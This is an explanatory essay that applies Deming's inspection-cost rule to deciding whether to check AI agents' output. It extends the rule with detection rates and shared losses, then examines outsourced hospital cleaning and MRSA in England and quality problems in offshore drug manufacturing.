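# Why organizations accept AI agents' work without fully checking it

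## When it pays to check work and when it does not

Checking finished work for errors before anyone uses it costs money, but so do the errors that get through unchecked, so every organization has to decide how much checking to pay for. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, can produce code, reports and documents for a small fraction of the cost of human labor. Finding the mistakes in that work still takes skilled people's time, so letting some errors through can cost less than looking for them.

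Manufacturers faced the same choice about whether to check the parts they bought. The simplest rule for deciding comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose teaching shaped quality control in Japanese industry from 1950 onward.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming (1989), in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, compared two costs to decide whether a factory should inspect the parts it buys before building them into a product. The check cost, k1, is what it costs to inspect one part. The failure cost, k2, is what it costs to take apart, repair, reassemble and retest a product when one bad part gets into production. The error rate, p, is the share of parts that are bad on arrival. The factory should inspect every part if p is higher than k1/k2, and none if p is lower.

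The rule holds under fairly strict assumptions. It covers one kind of part at a time and assumes that inspection catches every bad part. It also assumes that the factory tests every finished product before shipping it, that a bad part always makes the product fail this test, and that a good part never does. The supplier must provide spares to replace the bad parts. Finally, the process that makes the parts must be in statistical control, meaning that its error rate varies from batch to batch only by chance, and someone must keep a control chart, a running plot of results with calculated limits, to detect larger changes.

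Suppose the factory inspects every part. It pays k1 to inspect each one and, for the share p that turn out bad, k to find a good replacement, so the average cost per part is k1 + p × k. If it inspects nothing, it pays only when a bad part shows up in the final test, but then it pays k2 for the repair as well as k for the replacement, so the average cost per part is p × (k2 + k). The replacement cost, p × k, is the same in both cases, so inspecting everything is cheaper exactly when p × k2 exceeds k1, which means when p exceeds k1/k2.

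The factory should inspect either every part or none, because each inspection changes the expected cost by the same amount, k1 − p × k2. It should inspect them all if that amount is negative and none if it is positive. This reasoning holds only if the parts look alike before inspection and the total cost is the sum of the costs for each part.

Deming met a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. Only one or two in ten thousand were. The testing wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, nearly a tenth of the cost of making the set. In an example from the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, reviewing a transaction in one section cost 25 cents, and correcting an error further down the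 line cost $500 on average. Reviewing every transaction would therefore save money if more than one in 2,000 had an error. The section made at least one error in 1,000, so the bank did best to review them all.

Deming assumes that when a factory skips inspection on arrival, a final test still catches every bad part before a customer sees it. The factory pays for some repairs, but the customer is unaffected. This assumption matters a great deal for AI work because an organization that forwards an agent's report unread usually has no final test, so the person who finds the error is the one who relied on the report.

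### The four costs of quality

Quality engineers sort a company's quality costs into four groups. Prevention costs cover training, better design, clearer instructions and other ways to reduce errors. Appraisal costs cover inspection and testing. Internal failure costs come from scrapping or redoing faulty work that the company catches in time. External failure costs come from faulty work that reaches the customer, and they include complaints, refunds, lawsuits and lost business. In Deming's factory, k1 is an appraisal cost and k2 is an internal failure cost. Without the final test, k2 becomes an external failure cost, which is usually larger and always harder to count.

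Joseph Juran, another founder of modern quality control, built an economic argument on this kind of accounting. According to the textbook chapter *Quality Management Systems*, Juran could show that extra spending on prevention and inspection often more than paid for itself by reducing scrap, rework and complaints. Accounting departments could supply most of the figures, except for lost sales.

A small mistake can lead to several costs. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a trucking company whose drivers sometimes signed for ten cartons and brought back nine. Searching for the missing carton cost about $25, sending a driver back for it $15, and holding the other nine $10. If the carton never turned up, the customer could claim from $10 to $1,000 or more. Drivers averaged only about four mistakes of all kinds per year, but claims alone came to about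 $620,000 across 20 terminals.

Those costs can be counted, but in the same article Deming held that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost through it. This is a problem for a rule that divides by k2, the cost of a failure. Manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin, in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), found the formula logically sound but its failure cost hard to assess, because damage to the company's reputation dominates it.

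This difficulty is smaller than it looks, because the decision does not require an exact k2. The bank in the example above only had to judge whether a late correction cost more than $250, which is 25 cents divided by one in a thousand. The right decision was the same whether the true figure was $500 or $5,000. In *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, written at General Electric, Satterthwaite and Grad suggested a practical way to make this judgment, which is to ask how much the company would willingly spend to prevent a single complaint.

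They also noticed that most defects never cause a complaint, because engineers write safety margins into specifications and few customers use a product under the worst conditions. The cost of a missed defect is therefore the cost of a complaint multiplied by the chance that one follows. This calculation is sensible for a refrigerator part that works well enough, but it understates the cost of an error that harms someone when the harm is never traced back to the company.

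### Imperfect checks and losses that fall on others

Two variables adapt the rule to this kind of work. The detection rate, d, is the share of existing errors that a check finds. Deming warned that someone verifying transactions may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best. The borne share, b, is the share of the failure cost borne by the organization deciding whether to check. Clients, patients, courts or the public may bear the rest.

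Without checking, the organization's expected loss per item is p × b × k2. With checking, it pays k1 and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so its cost is k1 + p × (1 − d) × b × k2. The difference between the two is what checking saves, p × d × b × k2, less what it costs, k1. Checking pays for the organization when

p > k1 / (b × d × k2).

The expression on the right is the break-even error rate. If checking catches every error and the organization bears the full loss, this rate equals Deming's k1/k2. If checking misses errors or the organization bears only part of the loss, the rate rises, and the organization tolerates more errors before it starts checking. In the bank example, if reviewers found only half the errors, the break-even rate would double to one in 1,000, the lowest error rate the example assumed. At that error rate, reviewing everything would only break even, instead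 of being clearly worthwhile. For critical work, Deming recommended raising the detection rate by having two people do the same calculation independently from a clean copy and a machine compare the results.

A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent to prepare documents. Checking a document costs $4, an error that gets through costs $100, a check finds 60% of errors, and the firm bears the whole loss. Correcting a detected error costs nothing. The break-even error rate is 4 / (1 × 0.6 × 100), or 6.7%.

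Suppose the agent gets 8% of documents wrong. The firm checks each document, since 8% is above break-even. Each check costs $4, and the errors it misses cost another $3.20 per document on average, for a total of $7.20. The undetected error rate, meaning the share of documents that are wrong and reach use, is 3.2%. If the agent improves and gets 6% wrong, checking would cost $6.40 per document and not checking costs $6, so the firm stops checking. It then spends $1.20 less per document than before, but its undetected error rate nearly doubles, from 3.2% to 6%.

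So a better agent can lead to more errors in use, even when the firm is right to stop checking. This happens when the new error rate is below break-even but above the share of documents that used to be wrong after checking. Even a large improvement can have this effect. If the hypothetical agent's error rate fell from 16%, with checking, to 6.5%, without it, the share of wrong documents in use would rise slightly, from 6.4% to 6.5%.

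A firm that bears the whole loss from errors is at least weighing the right costs, but a firm that bears only part of it is not. If the hypothetical firm bears half the loss, its break-even error rate rises to 13.3%. At an error rate of 10%, it therefore does not check, since its own cost is $5 per document without checking and would be $6 with it. But the total cost per document, counting everyone's losses, is $10 without checking and would be $8 with it. The table compares the hypothetical cases.

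| Error rate | Borne share | Break-even error rate | Firm checks? | Firm's cost per document | Total cost per document | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 | 6.7% | Yes | $7.20 | $7.20 | 3.2% |
| 6% | 1 | 6.7% | No | $6.00 | $6.00 | 6% |
| 10% | 1 | 6.7% | Yes | $8.00 | $8.00 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 13.3% | No | $5.00 | $10.00 | 10% |

This example leaves out two costs that would both raise the break-even error rate. One is the cost of repair. Satterthwaite and Grad subtracted the cost of reworking a defective piece from the cost of letting it pass, because finding an error saves only the difference. If correcting a document cost the hypothetical firm $20, the break-even rate would rise from 6.7% to 8.3%. If repair costs more than the error does, checking is not worthwhile. They observed that factories knowingly use material outside its specification every day for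 this reason.

The other is the false alarm. *Selection of Quality-Inspection Procedures for Short-Run Productions* (Franceschini, Galetto and colleagues, 2018) models the costs of inspection when inspectors both miss real defects and report imaginary ones. If the hypothetical firm's checkers wrongly flagged 5% of the good documents, and sorting out each false alarm cost $20, break-even would be 8.2% even if repairs were free.

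Deming's restriction to a single part also has to be relaxed, because an agent's task has many steps and any of them can go wrong. In one of Deming's examples, an excellent welder fails on only one joint in 2,100, but a car's trunk has 70 welded joints, so one trunk in 30 leaks. By the same arithmetic, a hypothetical agent that takes 20 independent steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, would fail at about 18% of its tasks.

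Unlike identical parts, documents vary in difficulty, and a firm can use that to decide which ones to check. Suppose that a fifth of the hypothetical firm's documents are difficult and have a 20% error rate, while the rest have a 2.5% rate. The average is 6%, which is below break-even, so a firm that knows only the average checks nothing, at an average cost of $6 per document. If it could identify the difficult documents and checked only those, the average cost would fall to $4.40 and the undetected error rate to 3.6%. The all-or-none rule still applies, but to each class of work separately.

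### How cheap production raises the tolerated error rate

So far the firm has only decided whether to check, but in practice it also chooses who does the work. Suppose a person would charge the hypothetical firm $20 per document and get 2% of them wrong. With the borne share back at 1, the firm doesn't check the person's work, because 2% is far below break-even, and each document costs an average of $22 including errors. If an agent charges $0.50 for the same document, its unchecked work costs an average of $0.50 plus $100 times its error rate, which is less than $22 for any error rate below 21.5%.

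The person and the agent are equally good value when the agent makes almost eleven times as many errors. The extra error rate the firm will accept equals the production saving divided by the loss the firm bears on each error. Here, each dollar saved on production offsets one more percentage point of errors.

A firm that is free to check would check an agent with a 20% error rate, since checking saves money at any rate above 6.7%. Each document would cost the firm $12.50, made up of 50 cents for the agent's work, $4 for the check and $8 for the errors that the check misses. That is far less than the $22 cost of using a person, so the firm would be right to switch. But 8% of its documents would now be wrong in use, up from 2%. The checked agent stays cheaper than the person until its error rate reaches almost 44%, at which point 17.5% of documents in use would be wrong. Checking therefore limits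 the rise in tolerated errors but does not prevent it. And if a check cost $12.90 or more, as a specialist's time easily can, the firm would not check at any error rate up to 21.5%, the point at which an unchecked agent stops being cheaper than the person.

When the firm bears the whole loss from errors, accepting more of them in exchange for much cheaper documents can lower total cost as well as the firm's own. When it bears only a small share, its own cost can fall while total cost rises. If the hypothetical firm bore only a tenth of each loss, it would prefer the agent to the person at any error rate, because it could lose at most $10 on a document and would save $19.50 on production. Even at a 50% error rate, it would not check the agent's work. Its own cost would be $5.50 per document, but the total cost would be $50.50, against $22 for the person's work. Few firms could continue like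 this for long if customers noticed the errors, because those customers would take their business elsewhere and the firm would then bear a larger share of the loss.

### What a firm that never checks does not know

These calculations all assume that p is known. A firm learns p mainly by checking, so a firm that follows the rule and stops checking loses its main way to tell whether p still justifies that decision. Deming described a company that lowered its defect count by dismissing eight of its ten inspectors, which he said would work only until customers began returning defective products and filing claims.

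Deming advised readers never to be without information. Even under a policy of no inspection, he told them to look at all incoming material, perhaps skipping some batches. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), from the training newsletter SPC for Excel, likewise says that a buyer following the rule still inspects enough to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control.

Sampling is the usual way to do this. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers in the American telephone industry, popularized acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The handbook page *Test Product for Acceptability* traces its early military use to testing bullets in the Second World War. The army could not test every bullet because testing used them up, but without any testing, some might have failed in battle.

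Deming disliked using a sample to decide whether to accept a batch. If a process is in statistical control, defects fall at random, like coin tosses, so the defects in a sample don't help predict those in the rest of the batch. Sampling then costs money without improving the decision. In one of his examples, a component with a 2% error rate cost $24 to test and $780 to replace later. Testing would have saved money only if the error rate were above 3.1%, so the cheapest policy was not to inspect at all. Following the standard American military sampling plan would have doubled the cost. Satterthwaite and Grad agreed that inspection would have no use if every batch were of normal quality, so it is worthwhile only when some batches may be worse than the rest.

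That condition describes AI work rather well. The error rate changes when a vendor updates the model, an employee rewrites the instructions, or the firm gives the agent a new type of task. Deming wrote that a process has an identity only when it is in statistical control, because only then can anyone predict tomorrow's quality from today's. He advised keeping parts from two suppliers separate and applying the rule to each. The equivalent for agents would be to treat each model version and each type of task as a separate supplier, with its own record of errors.

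Deming recommended a rule by the statistician Joyce Orsini for when quality is unpredictable, which he called a state of chaos. Under the rule, a firm inspects everything if a failure costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, it tests 200 items, passes the remaining items if none is bad and inspects all of them if any is. The hypothetical firm, where a failure costs 25 times as much as a check, would test a sample. Anyone can apply the rule, but it is crude at that ratio. If 1% of documents had errors, a check of 200 that caught every error would find at least one 87% of the time, and the firm would then inspect the whole batch even though that would not be worth the cost.

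Checking a small random sample every week costs little. Suppose the hypothetical firm handles 1,000 documents a week at a 6% error rate and has stopped full checking but still checks 50 at random. Each check costs $4 and saves an average of $3.60 through the errors it finds, so the net cost is 40 cents per check, or $80 for the 200 checks made in four weeks. In that time the checkers should find about seven errors. If a model update raised the error rate to 15%, they would find about 18, which is above a control chart's limit for chance variation. Without the sample, the firm would continue to skip checks and lose $5 per document compared with checking, or $5,000 a week.

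The share of sampled documents in which checkers find an error is p × d, the product of the error rate and the detection rate. The firm needs only this figure to decide whether to check, since checking pays when p × d exceeds k1/(b × k2), which is 4% for a firm that bears the whole loss. But the figure doesn't show how many errors reach users. Checkers who find errors in 3.6% of documents may be catching 60% of the errors at a 6% error rate, or a third of them at a 10.8% rate. To tell which, the firm has to put some documents through a better, more expensive check as well. Deming recommended putting 200 items through both methods and counting the disagreements whenever a company considered replacing a trusted inspection method with a cheaper one.

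The closer the error rate is to break-even, the more checks a firm needs to tell which side it is on. The hypothetical firm would need thousands to be confident that its rate was 6% and not 6.7%. Knowing this would save it very little, however, because the two policies cost almost the same near break-even. Deming preferred to inspect everything in such cases, on the grounds that this gathered information fastest.

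Rare errors are harder to check for by sampling. Deming calculated that with one defect in 5,000 items, an inspector must go through 80,000 items to find 16, and the resulting estimate of the defect rate still has a standard error of 25%. Baudin considered a daily delivery of 1,000 parts from a supplier with three known defects per million. Without inspection, the delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects, and inspecting 510 of the parts raises that only to 99.8%. Sampling on an ordinary scale therefore gives almost no protection against rare and very costly failures, such as those at issue in the dispute over Amazon's outages. An average failure cost also describes such failures badly.

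Inspection also affects the people who do the work. Satterthwaite and Grad admitted that their formulas left this out, and that some inspection is worth doing even when their formulas don't justify it, because it pushes the supplier to improve later batches. This matters most when suppliers practice quality shading, which means saving money on aspects of quality that the contract does not specify or measure.

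Deming's larger objection to all inspection was that it comes too late. In his view, sampling cannot put quality into a product that lacks it, and a company should improve the process until few defects remain. In cost terms, it should spend on prevention until p is so low that checking no longer saves money. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, reviewed several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that practice followed Deming's rule and that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of those cases, the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop.

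An organization that rents its agents from an AI company has even less control over how they are made. Deming considered a buyer in a similar position, who depends on a material of erratic quality. The material is a by-product that makes up less than 1% of the supplier's business, so the supplier has no reason to invest in improving it. Deming advised the buyer to treat the material as naturally impure, like iron ore, and either build a refinery or pay someone else to refine it.

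## Outsourced hospital cleaning in England

Deming's buyer could measure the impurities in the material, but a hospital that hires a cleaning company often can't measure how clean its surfaces are, because a surface that looks clean may still carry bacteria. The company keeps whatever it saves on the work, while patients bear much of the harm from poor cleaning. English hospitals have outsourced cleaning on a large scale since the 1980s, and two studies have compared infection rates under outsourced and in-house cleaning.

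### The 1983 tendering policy

In February 1983 the British government consulted health authorities, the public bodies that then ran hospitals, on a plan to put cleaning, catering and laundry out to competitive tender. It issued the final instructions that September, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The three services cost about £950 million in 1982–83. Authorities contracted out less than £17 million of that, or under 2%, according to *Using Private Enterprise in Government* (1984), a Treasury memorandum to the Cabinet.

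The policy gave authorities a strong reason to look for savings. Kenneth Clarke, a health minister, told Parliament that districts could keep everything they saved and should spend it on extra services for patients (Hansard, 1984). The policy also left contractors free to save on labor. In November 1983 the health department sent authorities specimen contracts and told them not to specify the pay or working conditions of contractors' staff, according to a later parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1986).

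Tendering produced large early savings. *Facility Management Services in UK Hospitals* (Podaneva and Picard, 2023) cites a 1987 study by Domberger and colleagues in which tendering cut cleaning costs by 34% where a private company won the contract and by 22% where a public provider did. Much of the saving therefore came from competition rather than private ownership. Some of it came from employing fewer people. *Making Connections*, a report for UNISON, the main union of British public-service workers, points out that the number of NHS cleaners halved in the period when tendering came in and rates of MRSA, a form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists common antibiotics, rose. But many other things changed in hospitals over those years, and UNISON did not argue that dirt was the only cause of the rise.

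### Why cleanliness is hard to write into a contract

A contract can state how often someone mops a ward and which products they use, but the result that matters is harder to specify. *Not in their hands only*, a 2022 article on hospital hygiene, reviews evidence that successful cleaning depends on bed turnover, storage space for equipment, and how much time the staff have. The hospital controls much of this, so a contractor can often blame it for a poor result, and may be right.

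Paying the contractor according to infection rates would not solve the problem, because bacteria also spread on hands and it is usually impossible to trace a patient's infection to one missed surface. For a long time it was not clear that cleaning made much difference. In a 2008 review, *Importance of the environment in meticillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus acquisition*, the microbiologist Stephanie Dancer acknowledged that there had been little evidence of a link between cleaning and MRSA, but argued that removing dirt might do more to control it than people had thought. So for the first 25 years of tendering, hospitals bought cleaning without knowing how much harm worse cleaning would do.

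### The argument about contractors and quality

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should provide a service through its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. The choice would hardly matter if a contract could cover everything, because the government could impose the same requirements on either. It matters in their model because nobody can specify every aspect of quality in advance, and whoever controls the facility decides what the contract leaves open.

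The manager of the service can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth h(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which brings a benefit of v(i) after its costs. The contract is vague enough that neither change breaches it. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it to a court.

The outcome is best for both sides together when the last pound spent on each kind of effort returns exactly one pound, after counting the harm to quality. In symbols, c′(e) − h′(e) = 1 and v′(i) = 1, where c′(e) is the extra saving from one more pound of effort, and h′(e) and v′(i) are defined in the same way.

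A contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving, so it continues cutting until c′(e) = 1 and ignores the harm. In the model, this causes quality shading. To be paid for an improvement, however, the contractor has to renegotiate, and in the model the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops improving quality too early, when v′(i)/2 = 1.

A government employee needs approval for both kinds of change. The harm from a cost cut then counts in the bargaining, but the employee gets at most half of any net gain, and less if someone else could carry out the idea. So the employee does too little of both. In this model, a contractor always has lower costs than an employee, but its quality may be higher or lower.

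Suppose that spending e thousand pounds of effort on cost-cutting saves 4√e thousand, and that lower quality offsets three-quarters of the saving. The contractor would spend £4,000 of effort to save £8,000, for a profit of £4,000. Quality would fall by £6,000, leaving a joint loss of £2,000. The best joint outcome would be to spend £250 to save £2,000, with a £1,500 loss in quality, for a gain of £250. An employee whom nobody could replace would spend less effort on cost-cutting than this, but would still produce a joint gain of about £190.

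Every cut in this example saves more than the harm it causes. The contractor does damage only by spending so much effort on savings that are mostly offset by that harm. Hart and colleagues assume throughout that cuts work this way, but they mention that a cut could also do more harm than it saves, as when a prison company fails to train its guards. That would strengthen the case against the contractor, and it is the possibility to worry about in a hospital, where skipping a cheap task might cause an expensive infection.

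They favor outsourcing when cost-cutting does little harm to quality, as in garbage collection, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives to improve anything. A contract that specifies results well can also strengthen the case for outsourcing. They consider weapons suitable for private production for this reason, since a buyer can test whether a weapon performs. Competition can also strengthen the case if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. They favor in-house provision when the harm to quality nearly cancels the saving and either there is little scope for improving quality or employees have about as much incentive to improve it as a contractor.

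Hart and colleagues were thinking mainly of prisons, but their evidence on them was thin. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. In New Jersey, ESMOR won a contract for an immigration detention center by assuming low wages in its bid. The contract specified the types of workers it should hire, yet ESMOR was able to employ former warehouse guards to guard detainees. It also broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did little about it. A more detailed contract would not have helped much with the training violations, because someone still had to check that ESMOR was following it.

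Hospital cleaning is like garbage collection if a dirty ward is merely unpleasant, but closer to the prison case if dirt spreads infection. Competition is a weak safeguard because patients can't see bacteria and rarely choose a hospital for its cleaning contractor. The argument therefore depends on how much harm poor cleaning does, which has to be measured.

### Infection rates in outsourced and in-house hospitals

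*Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) compared 126 English acute hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals, over 2010–2014. Contractors cleaned 51 trusts and in-house staff cleaned 75. In 2010, the outsourced trusts had 2.28 MRSA infections per 100,000 bed-days (one bed-day is one patient in a bed for one day), compared with 1.46 at the in-house trusts.

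After adjusting for measured differences between the trusts, Toffolutti and colleagues estimated a much smaller gap of 0.22 infections per 100,000 bed-days (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). Comparing each outsourced trust with similar in-house trusts gave a gap of 0.29. A selection model, which is meant to correct for unmeasured reasons why some trusts outsource, gave a similar estimate, but it was not statistically significant. The raw gap is for a single year and the adjusted gap is for the whole period, so adjustment may not explain all of the difference between them.

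Other results fit the idea that contractors saved money by doing less. Outsourced trusts had fewer cleaning staff per bed, and their patients rated them as less clean. They also spent less on cleaning. Podaneva and Picard put the study's estimate of the saving, and another from Scotland, at between 7.5% and 10%. According to a University of Oxford press release on the study, 63% of staff in outsourced hospitals reported having hand-washing facilities available, against 68% elsewhere. This difference could count against the main finding. Contractors may have failed to refill the soap, but a shortage of sinks would suggest that the outsourced hospitals had other hygiene problems that the cleaning companies didn't cause.

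Elkomy, Cookson and Jones (2019) studied 130 English acute trusts from 2010–11 to 2013–14. *Cheap and Dirty*, a summary from the Office of Health Economics, a research institute where Cookson worked, reports that contracted-out cleaning was cheaper, but patients rated the cleaning of wards and bathrooms as worse, and MRSA rates were higher. The MRSA result is the most important, because supporters of outsourcing had argued that cleaning was separate enough from medical care for a hospital to contract it out safely.

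Their method controls for each trust and each year. Controlling for the trust removes the effect of anything about it that stays the same, such as an old building or unusually sick patients, which Toffolutti and colleagues could remove only if they had measured it. But under this method, a trust that never changes its cleaning arrangements provides almost no information about outsourcing, so the estimate depends heavily on the few trusts that switched. Those trusts may have switched because of a new building or a financial crisis that also affected infections. Toffolutti and colleagues, by contrast, left out trusts that switched, so they were always comparing different hospitals with one another.

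The two studies agree, but they cover largely the same trusts in the same years, so they don't independently confirm each other. Neither assigned cleaning contracts at random. Together they make it likely that outsourced cleaning was cheaper and somewhat worse. They are weaker evidence that it caused infections, and even weaker evidence of how many it caused.

### What the saving cost, and who paid

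The estimated effect is small in absolute terms. Suppose a hypothetical trust has 250,000 bed-days a year, or about 685 occupied beds, and spends £4 million a year on in-house cleaning. If outsourcing cut that spending by 7.5%, the lower estimate, the trust would save £300,000 a year. A gap of 0.22 MRSA infections per 100,000 bed-days would mean 0.55 extra infections a year, or about one every 22 months. No manager could distinguish that increase from ordinary variation in the trust's own records, and detecting it took data from more than a hundred trusts.

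OHE estimates that the NHS has 300,000 hospital-acquired infections of all kinds each year, costing over £1 billion, or about £3,300 each. At that rate, the hypothetical trust's extra MRSA infections would cost about £1,800 a year to treat. MRSA is probably more expensive to treat than the average infection, but each case would have to cost about £545,000 to cancel the saving, or £308,000 at the top of the confidence interval. Treatment costs would be far lower than that, though including the cost of deaths might cancel the saving.

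On MRSA treatment costs alone, outsourcing was clearly worthwhile for the trust. It might not have been if poor cleaning also spread other infections, which neither study measured. At £3,300 each, about 90 extra infections a year would cancel the £300,000 saving. If the 300,000 cases were spread evenly across 130 trusts, each would have about 2,300, so a 4% rise in all infections would be enough. Podaneva and Picard put the increase in MRSA that Toffolutti and colleagues found at 28%, seven times as large.

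| Effect of outsourcing on the hypothetical trust | Amount per year | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper cleaning | £300,000 saved | The trust's cleaning budget |
| Treating 0.55 extra MRSA infections | £1,800 | Mostly the trust's clinical budget |
| Treating other infections, if all kinds rose by 4% | About £300,000 | Mostly the trust's clinical budget |
| Pain, lost earnings and deaths | Not priced | Patients and their families |

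The manager who signs the cleaning contract sees the first row in the accounts. The costs in the second and third rows are spread across wards as longer stays and extra drugs, with nothing to connect them to cleaning. Unless the contract includes penalties, the contractor bears none of these costs, so its borne share is close to zero and it has almost no reason to check its own work. The trust's share is larger but still leaves out what patients suffer, so even a trust that knew exactly how many infections poor cleaning caused would check too little.

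### Later checking and policy

Under the NHS Plan of 2000, the government provided an extra £31 million for cleaning and sent inspection teams to every hospital, according to *Hospital cleaning*, a page by the European Services Strategy Unit, a critic of outsourcing. The share of trusts with a good standard of cleanliness rose from 20% in autumn 2000 to nearly 80% by summer 2004. The money and the inspections came together, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. Inspectors also judge mainly what they can see, which gives hospitals and contractors a reason to concentrate on visible dirt.

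Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland rejected outsourced cleaning. Podaneva and Picard date the Scottish decision to 2008 and trace the Welsh one to a 2007 coalition agreement. Both came before the two studies, so neither government can have relied on them. England still lets trusts choose whether to outsource. According to the European Services Strategy Unit, contractors held about half of cleaning contracts in 2002. Podaneva and Picard put the share at 37% in 2013, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

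Podaneva and Picard describe a wider return to in-house services and attribute it mainly to falling quality, citing the same two infection studies. They also develop a theoretical model of who should build and maintain hospitals. They deliberately exclude cheaper labor from it, so the model can't show whether the savings on cleaning were worth the infections.

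## Medicines made in offshore plants

When a hospital employs its own cleaners, no contractor can profit by skimping on the work. A drug company that runs its own factories is in a similar position, because it bears the recalls and fines if one of them cuts corners. Even so, inspectors found more quality problems in American companies' Puerto Rican plants than in the same companies' mainland plants.

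### Plants with the same owner

Gray, Roth and Leiblein (2011), in *Quality Risk in Offshore Manufacturing*, matched 30 drug plants in Puerto Rico with 30 on the US mainland, pairing plants that had the same parent company and made the same broad type of product. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants*, 16 American companies owned the plants and managed them directly rather than using contractors. Puerto Rico is a US territory, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected both groups. Drug companies began moving to Puerto Rico in the 1970s because of tax incentives, according to the FDA (2019), so cheap production was not the main attraction.

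FDA inspectors check whether a plant follows good manufacturing practice, the required procedures that make defects less likely. The FDA puts each inspection into one of three classes: no action, voluntary action for minor problems, or official action for major problems that the plant must correct or face sanctions. Gray and colleagues collected the inspections from 1994 to 2007 and asked four experts, one of whom had worked at the FDA for 34 years, to score the possible outcomes. They used the scores to measure each plant's quality risk, meaning its tendency to break the required procedures.

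On average, the Puerto Rican plants had a significantly higher quality risk than the mainland plants. In Medical Xpress' *Quality problems more likely in offshore drug plants, study finds* (2011), Gray said the chance of getting a bad drug was very low from a mainland plant and slightly greater, but still very low, from a Puerto Rican one. Even this difference is an inference, because the study measured broken procedures, not defective drugs. Who's On The Move's *Offshoring can endanger pharmaceutical quality, Clemson researcher says* (2011) notes that inspectors followed the same protocols and arrived unannounced in both places, so stricter inspection in Puerto Rico is an unlikely explanation for the higher risk.

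The gap remained after Gray and colleagues allowed for the plant's distance from headquarters, the education of the local population and the number of similar plants nearby. They concluded that the most likely remaining cause was the difficulty of passing on know-how across differences in language and culture. Much of what keeps a plant reliable is tacit knowledge, which is hard to capture in manuals and which people learn by working with someone who has it. One manager in Puerto Rico told Gray that nobody there knew what world-class quality control looked like. Gray suggested sending managers and line workers from the best mainland plants to work there temporarily.

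They reached this explanation by ruling out others, so the real cause could still be a difference between the plants that they didn't measure. Gray accepted that it might be something peculiar to Puerto Rico. The island's pharmaceutical industry association called the explanation subjective and speculative, and pointed to 40 years of successfully transferring complex products, according to News is My Business' *PIA balks at ‘subjective’ pharma quality study*. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the difference in inspection results.

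Distance also makes staff harder to supervise. Pharma Manufacturing's *From the Editor* (2011) summarizes the argument that employees at a distant plant may quietly bend a procedure when following it is expensive or would delay a delivery. Head office sees the delivery date and the budget, but not the skipped step. This resembles quality shading, except that the company doing it may also pay for it. In 2010, US authorities fined GlaxoSmithKline $750 million over problems at its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, according to Pharmafile's *Offshoring pharma manufacturing increases risk, says study* (2011). Roth suspected that executives underestimated such risks when choosing where to produce.

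### Generic drugs made in India

Generic drugs are cheaper copies of brand-name drugs, and they account for about 90% of US prescriptions. Researchers had struggled to compare them by country because the FDA treats a drug's place of manufacture as confidential. For *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), Noh, Gray, Ball and colleagues extracted factory identifiers from a database of drug labels, then used FDA approval numbers to link each drug to reports of adverse events. George Ball described this method to a US Senate committee in *Prescription for Trouble* (2025). They compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route into the body. Such drugs have equivalent designs, so a difference in outcomes suggests a difference in manufacturing.

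The sample had 1,284 drugs from emerging economies and 1,159 equivalents from advanced ones, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. Thomas (2025) reports in *Study finds significantly higher adverse events in generic drugs imported from India* that India made 93% of the first group and the US 81% of the second. The drugs from emerging economies had 54% more serious adverse events, which include hospitalization, disability and death. The Kelley School of Business, where Ball works, gives the same figure for India compared with the United States, after adjusting for sales volume and other factors. Generics that had been on the market for several years accounted for the entire difference.

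The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug companies, rejected the study, the Deccan Herald reported. It objected that adverse event reports do not prove that a drug caused the event, and that the FDA's database does not record how many people took each drug. The adjustment for sales volume largely addresses the objection about missing patient numbers. The objection about causation is correct, since patients fall ill for many reasons. Ball replied that if the errors in the reports were random, they would tend to hide a difference between countries rather than create one.

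Errors that are not random would be a bigger problem. A pharmacist who distrusts Indian drugs, for example, might be quicker to report a bad reaction to one. But this distrust should affect new generics as well as old ones, and only the old ones showed a difference. Differences between the patients are harder to rule out, for instance if sicker people more often received the Indian version of an older drug.

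The Alliance also argued that Indian and American generics must meet the same approval standards. This doesn't answer the study, which is about what factories do after approval. A stronger argument was that Indian plants do well in FDA inspections. The share of those inspections that ended in official action fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, when the worldwide figure was 14%. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the inspectors could see.

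### Inspections announced in advance

The FDA usually inspects American drug plants without warning. It has traditionally given plants in India and China weeks or months of notice, partly because inspectors needed visas and travel arrangements. This notice gives the plants time to clean up or hide evidence. ScienceAlert mentions an Indian manufacturer caught shredding documents the night before an inspection.

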